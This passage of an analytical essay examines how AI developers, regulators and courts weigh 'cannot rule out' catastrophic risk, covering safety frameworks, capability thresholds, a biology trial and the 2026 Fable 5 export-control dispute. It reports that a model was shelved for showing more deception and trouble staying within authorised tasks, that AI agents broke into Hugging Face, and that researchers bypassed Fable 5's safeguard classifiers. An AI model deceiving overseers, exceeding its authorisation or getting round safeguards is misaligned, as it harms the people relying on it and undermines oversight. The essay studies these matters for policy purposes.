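Pruss (2022) proposes trimming the extremes instead. In this example, the minister would rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the worst 1 in 10,000. The attacks would all be at the worst end of the ranking, with a total probability of 1 in 1,000, so trimming would remove only a tenth of them. Pruss admits that the right cut-off remains "mysterious".

Small probabilities also add up over repeated decisions, which Pruss considers the biggest objection to ignoring them. If companies release 1,000 models and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. A minister who applied the cut-off to each release separately would never see a reason to act. The minister could avoid this by applying the cut-off to a policy of allowing all such releases.

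Petra Kosonen argues, according to an EA Forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that a probability cut-off would protect people from Pascal's mugger without defeating the case for giving priority to future generations. But that depends on how low the cut-off is. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which would treat the second adviser's estimate as zero. The minister would then reject even the $50 million filter. If the true probability were 1 in 15,000, the expected loss from the attack would be about $67 million, and the filter would have been worth buying.

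## How AI safety rules turn "cannot rule out" into a restriction

Buffon's cut-off was a probability, but the companies that build the most capable AI models use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards or a halt. A developer can therefore restrict the virology model without anyone estimating how likely an attack is.

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

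### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI tracks a capability only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This criterion is about whether the harm is possible. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must be unable to cause it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. None of these criteria concerns how likely the harm is.

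OpenAI then sets thresholds. A model is "High" in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Probability has some influence, because OpenAI associates this threshold with a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. But OpenAI doesn't define "significant", and the threshold is based only on what the model can do.

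The next step is to test the model. It would be unethical to have a novice try to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as questions about failed laboratory experiments. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, which do not directly measure the chance of an attack. OpenAI treats each score as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get better results from it.

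A group of senior staff reviews the scores and other evidence, makes a "holistic judgment", and advises OpenAI's leadership, which accepts or rejects the advice. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards before release. If it reaches the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development and halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

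At this last step, OpenAI does evaluate how likely severe harm is with the safeguards in place, and it releases the model only if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It gives no figure for what counts as sufficient either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### Safeguards unless the tests are reassuring

Under a rule-out standard, a developer applies safeguards when test results are inconclusive, which they often are. Suppose the threshold is 60 on some scale of ability, and testers can say only that a model is between 50 and 70. A rule-out standard requires safeguards for this model, while a rule that waits for proof of danger does not. The rule-out standard also requires safeguards for more models when tests are less precise. If a cruder test can place a weaker model only between 25 and 65, that model needs safeguards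 too, although it is probably below the threshold.

Anthropic adopted such a standard in October 2024. Until then, it had specified its tests in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it began to require "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far" from the thresholds because tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious.

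In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used those protections. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It kept open the option of removing the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

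The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to mistakenly block some legitimate work and moderately increase its computing costs, so *C* was small compared with the cost of withholding the model.

The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next, most advanced one whether or not the threshold required them, partly to get practice using them. A model could still pass, as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 protections because its improvements did not bring it near the threshold.

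OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the system High in biology but acknowledges that OpenAI lacks "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience, but it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions correctly, compared with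 an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. But SecureBio, which ran that test, had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an independent commentary, concluded that the new system performed similarly to models like o3. OpenAI explained the stricter rating by saying that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements can together take a model across a threshold. A developer who looked only at the latest improvement could keep releasing stronger models forever without ever applying the stricter rating. But this argument would have applied equally well to the model before or the model after, so it explains why OpenAI had to start somewhere but not why it started with ChatGPT agent.

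OpenAI's Boaz Barak said publicly that releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible," Fortune (2025) reported, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, commends the rating as a model for other developers. OpenAI later justified a High rating for GPT-5 in the same words.

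### The frameworks in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were either dangerous or safe, a situation Anthropic (2026) calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

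Anthropic rewrote its policy that month and now recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the developer's models will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That is a claim about probability, although Anthropic puts no figure on "significantly". It promises less about its own conduct. It will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publish regular risk reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not make the risks acceptable.

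The policy in force since July 2026 has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as covid-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise help.

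In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If a model reaches the higher threshold, Anthropic has promised to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat, but it has not promised to withhold the model.

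Anthropic has had similar trouble ruling out the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for that ability, but reported that confidently ruling it out was "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

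In August 2026 OpenAI applied a rule-out standard to cyberattacks. After early tests of an unreleased model called Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

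Astra is a good example of "cannot rule out" working as an early warning, since the precautions began more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm conclusion. But it is a single case, and OpenAI made both judgements itself. The precautions were also expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. (Astra played no part in the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

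Google DeepMind comes closer to using expected loss. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first biology threshold if its help would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Taken literally, this requires multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, but the company does not say how much expected harm is too much. It also sets a lower alert level on its tests so that it can respond before a model reaches the threshold.

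### Risk in the law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds the same two elements in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. But the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs stricter oversight, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. Probability therefore matters less for which models the strictest rules cover than for what their developers must do. Developers can comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to estimate both probability and severity, in words if they prefer.

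California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model, such as a textbook. Developers therefore can't discount information just because a rival's chatbot would provide it.

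New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In negligence cases, courts sometimes use a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which people should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or *C* < *pH* in the symbols used earlier. A court that read "unreasonable" this way would have had to compare *p* with the break-even probability. But the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when signing the bill removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

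The table compares the main phrases with the evidence that would probably satisfy them.

| Rule | Key phrase | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 | "could not rule out" | To avoid the safeguards, test results well short of the threshold |
| Anthropic, recommendation to all developers | "a strong argument" | Proof that safeguards are hard to get around, or that the model gives little useful help |
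| OpenAI, High threshold | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | A trial in which novices do much better with the model than with the tools of 2021 |
| EU AI Act | "probability of an occurrence of harm" | An estimate of likelihood as well as severity |
| California's SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | A credible route to the listed harm, with more than a trivial chance of happening |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | "unreasonable risk" | A risk too large to be worth the benefits of release |

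California's law relies heavily on the companies' own rules. Developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to restrict any model it cannot prove safe than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so the law may reward vague promises.

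OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties under California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). That document notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could pose a catastrophic risk under one but not the other. Governments can also bypass all these definitions, as the United States did when it used export controls to force the withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026.

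### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to test them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks similar to the steps in building a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

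Such small numbers leave a lot of room for error. The completion rate with AI help was 0.79 times the rate without it. A standard approximation for the 95% range around that ratio is

$$0.79 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{77}+\frac{1}{5}-\frac{1}{76}}}$$

which runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by four-fifths or nearly tripling it. It does exclude very large effects. If AI help had enabled a quarter of novices to finish, about 19 of the 77 should have done so, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely.

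Hong and colleagues also found that the group with AI help did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15% before any help from more capable AI. If AI doubled the share of trained people who could make the virus, and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to roughly 0.3%. That increase of 0.15 percentage points is above the break-even probability of 0.1% for the $1 billion restriction in the earlier example. A trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

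The participants were also novices doing harmless work for a limited time. Righetti's attackers have relevant training, and the experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected such people to benefit more than novices. The trial took place in mid-2025, so its models were about a year and a half older than those on sale in December 2026. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show that Claude Mythos 5.2 wouldn't.

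### Is the standard too strict?

A rule-out standard makes sense when tests understate what a model can do and a mistake would be irreversible. A developer can later remove an unnecessary filter, but nobody can undo an epidemic or take back model weights that thieves have copied. If developers wait for proof from a trial, its results may also be out of date by the time it ends.

The break-even calculation shows the limits of this argument. Let *c* be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and *L* the expected yearly loss that the capability would add if the developer took no precautions. A safeguard that costs *C* a year and prevents all of that loss is worth having when *c* is above *C/L*.

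In Righetti's scenario of a much more capable AI system, *L* is about $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth having if there is more than a 1% chance that the model has the capability. A developer who "cannot rule out" the capability will usually think the chance is at least that high. A ban that costs $50 billion a year would be worth having only if the chance were above 50%. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance, so it can justify the safeguard but is too vague to justify the ban. If *L* were only $10 billion, even the safeguard would be worth having only if the chance were above 10%.

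Claude Sonnet 4 passed in 2025, and Mythos 5.2 passed at the higher biology threshold in 2026. Anthropic required models to be far enough from the threshold, which is easier to show than complete safety. Critics object that no model can ever pass, because no finite number of tests can prove that a danger is absent. This objection has more force for a model near the threshold, where Anthropic found that its tests were inconclusive.

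If every new model needs the same safeguards, outsiders also learn little about how dangerous a particular model is from a developer's decision to apply them. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak.

A strict standard can also give a developer an incentive to underestimate danger. The ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, but those Anthropic had planned for later thresholds were much more demanding, and failing to meet them could have meant a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic worried this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached those thresholds. Williams and Freund were uneasy about losing the pause commitment, but on balance they preferred that the company say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep.

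The other main objection is that rule-out standards neglect marginal risk. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and for its higher biology threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore seem to add a lot of risk even if several rival models already offer the same help.

But if companies compare each model only with its current rivals, ten of them could release equally dangerous models and each truthfully say that its own adds almost no risk, even if together they made an attack much easier. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. Both companies have adopted a compromise. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce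 the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic needs approval from its board and an independent trust if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, and it must still acknowledge when the total risk is significant.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism of much of the research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They find that AI researchers tend to call a system safe because its developer cannot find problems with it just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves some way towards this view. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation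 before a developer continues certain kinds of training, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They cover written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate the 2026 revisions. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly measures how far a framework is from those researchers' own ideal.

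One criterion was whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "acceptable" without defining them. A company that stated a limit could still restrict any model it could not show to be below that limit. Outsiders would then know what the company was trying to rule out, and could object that the limit was too high or too low.

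## AI disputes in which the two kinds of argument met

Safety frameworks cover developers' decisions about their own models. Since 2024, a state governor, the US Commerce Department, members of Congress and a group of campaigners have also tried to decide whether the public should have access to a model at all. If Furedi is right, the claim that a catastrophe could happen probably prevailed in most of these disputes.

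### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026, and both were offline three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so the company gave it only to a few organisations for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

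Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

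On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the export-control laws. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

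The government feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and use Mythos in cyberattacks. It gave no public estimate of how likely this was, and the law did not require one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services will obtain a product. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

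### Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic answered with a comparison instead of a probability estimate. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, reported that the bypass had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling models for this reason at every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

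By 30 June Anthropic also had evidence that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to lose. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

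The comparison did not persuade the government. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had compared the results of one bypass with what rival models could do, while the official compared the whole model behind the safeguards with its rivals. On the official's view, even a harmless bypass could matter as a sign that a more serious one might follow.

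How strong a sign it was depends on how common minor bypasses are. Let *U* be the statement that hostile users will soon find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and let *N* be the discovery of a narrow one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(U\mid N)}{P(\text{not }U\mid N)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(N\mid U)}{P(N\mid \text{not }U)}$$

Suppose an official thinks *U* has a 5% chance of being true before hearing from Amazon, and that researchers are certain to find a narrow bypass if *U* is true. If they would also find one 90% of the time when *U* is false, Amazon's report raises the official's estimate only to about 5.5%. If they would find one only 20% of the time when *U* is false, the estimate rises to about 21%.

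Amazon's report should have raised estimates only slightly. Anthropic had warned when it launched Fable 5 that people would find some bypasses, and Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts think every current model has them.

Anthropic's statement also conceded that people would probably find universal bypasses eventually. An official could treat that as a reason to keep Fable 5 off the market regardless of Amazon's report, but the same reason applied equally on 9 June, when Anthropic released the model. Axios's source close to the company said the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected.

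Anthropic's warning about halting all new models is correct if the standard is that no bypass may exist, because no developer can currently meet that standard. The official who spoke to Axios had in mind a narrower rule that would send only models at Mythos's level or above through the government. At first that rule would have covered only one company's models, but its rivals were catching up. By the end of June OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

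### Sacks's account and its rivals

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and had issued the order "reluctantly" after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the possibility of an attack led the government only to make a request, and it issued the order because Anthropic refused.

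A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation. The two sides agree that the company did not withdraw the models voluntarily, but disagree on whether it had a fair chance to fix the problem first.

The government may also have had other motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had sought to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a report that officials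 suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The report did not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post found that trust had broken down before Amazon called. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If this is right, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted, and the case is weaker evidence for Furedi's thesis than it appears.

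Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by introducing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep presenting your product as a weapon.

Girnus has a point, because officials had heard about the danger from the people who knew the model best. But Anthropic had warned about the model without its safeguards, which is consistent with its position that Fable 5, with them, was about as risky as models already on sale. Governments that treat such warnings as grounds for a ban also give developers a reason to stop issuing them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that the order would make AI companies less open with the government.

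Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "simply cartoonish". He found it inconsistent that an administration willing to export advanced AI chips to China would stop people in Britain from using an American model. A similar objection defeated Australia's salmon ban, but the export-control letter did not have to pass a trade tribunal's test of consistency. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

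### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

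Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic does not say how much more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that found the same flaws, so the classifier probably did little to limit what attackers could learn. The classifier may be useful mainly as a buffer, because Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the safeguards reaches only harmless material.

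Suppose that losing the models for those weeks cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million, and that an attack through a universal bypass would do $50 billion of damage. The order would be worth its cost if it reduced the probability of such an attack by more than one percentage point. A temporary withdrawal could do that only if hostile users would otherwise have found and used a universal bypass within those weeks, or if it led to lasting improvements in security. The government's extra access to future models might be such an improvement.

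The possibility claim prevailed on 12 June but kept the models off the market only briefly. A universal bypass was still possible on 1 July. Bove (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the dispute ended roughly where it began, except that Anthropic promised to work more closely with the government.

### A scale for bypasses

During the dispute, neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Anthropic published after the models returned has four criteria.

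| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass takes attackers well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

Raters add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. They can raise the level if the total seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. A bypass that scores zero for capability gain is level 0, whatever its other scores.

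The draft roughly follows the logic of expected loss, although it contains no probabilities. Capability gain and breadth mostly affect how much harm an attacker could do (*H*), while the other two criteria mostly affect how likely an attack is (*p*). Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, because log(*pH*) = log *p* + log *H*. Anthropic's scale is only loosely logarithmic, so this is an approximation.

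Capability gain measures marginal risk. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass that Amazon reported would probably score zero too.

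The scale would count the June bypass as harmless, which obviously suits Anthropic, though Amazon is helping to write the scale. Like any comparison with current tools, it will give the same bypass a lower score as rival models improve, even if attacks become easier overall. It also grades only bypasses that somebody has found, so it would not have settled the dispute over what the next one might allow.

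### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model had behaved in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

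It is much easier to estimate how often a model fails when failures have been observed than when they are only possible. If a model exceeds its instructions in 30 of 1,000 representative test tasks, its true failure rate is probably between 2% and 4%. A developer can compare that rate with an earlier model's and check whether a repair has lowered it. Trials without any failures only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

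A failure rate still isn't the probability of a catastrophe. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of the model, he noted that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

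OpenAI probably had reasons besides the evidence for withholding the model. It set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so nobody had to persuade an opponent. Two months earlier, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another incident would have been embarrassing. The delay was also short. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

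### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case in which a possibility claim about AI lost. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

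Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Earlier that month, Newsom had publicly distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones and said he could not solve everything.

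Newsom's point about smaller models is a comparison, like Anthropic's reply in June 2026, but a weaker one, because Anthropic had tested specific rival models. In 2024 the most expensive models were generally also the most capable, so Newsom was mostly predicting what smaller ones might do later. His argument was a possibility claim too, and it could equally have supported a broader bill.

Newsom did not estimate the probability of a critical harm or compare it with the bill's cost. At a hypothetical cost to developers of $100 million a year, the bill would have been worth having if it lowered the yearly probability of a $1 trillion attack by one in ten thousand. An opponent who accepted those dollar figures would have had to argue either that the yearly risk was below one in ten thousand or that the bill would not reduce it by that much. Anthropic came closer to making this comparison in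 August 2024, when it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

Politics may explain the veto better than either argument. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California, where many of the companies are based. Newsom's *K*, the personal loss he would suffer from restricting, was therefore high. A year later, he signed SB 53, which mainly required companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The industry resisted that bill less.

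### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or releasing any new AI models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems.

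The groups rely partly on harm that has already happened, including cyberattacks by AI systems. They also argue that companies trying to build systems as capable as people could permanently lose control of them. As evidence, they cite the companies' own admissions that AI could one day destroy humanity. Developers' warnings also became evidence against them in the case of Fable 5.

In one such admission, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". He did not define "badly" or give a period, and the figure covers AI as a whole, not the next models from five companies, so it is not a usable estimate of the harm a freeze would prevent. An estimate that high would justify almost any restriction, but the groups would need to show how much a freeze would reduce the risk if developers elsewhere carried on.

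The suit is still undecided. The groups say they have had to divert money and staff from other work, which may give them the kind of injury that Wagner lacked in the collider case. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim under the same law in 2023. But a court that usually wants proof of likely harm before it issues an injunction would have to depart far from that practice to halt most of an industry. It might more easily issue a narrower order based on the documented cyberattacks.

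### The federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI models' abilities grow.

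The government blocked two models in June without any of these laws. A new law could require it to publish its reasons and apply the same test to every developer. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The regulator's power would depend on how the law defined "dangerous". A regulator that could block any model it could not prove safe would have more power than one that first had to find a significant risk.

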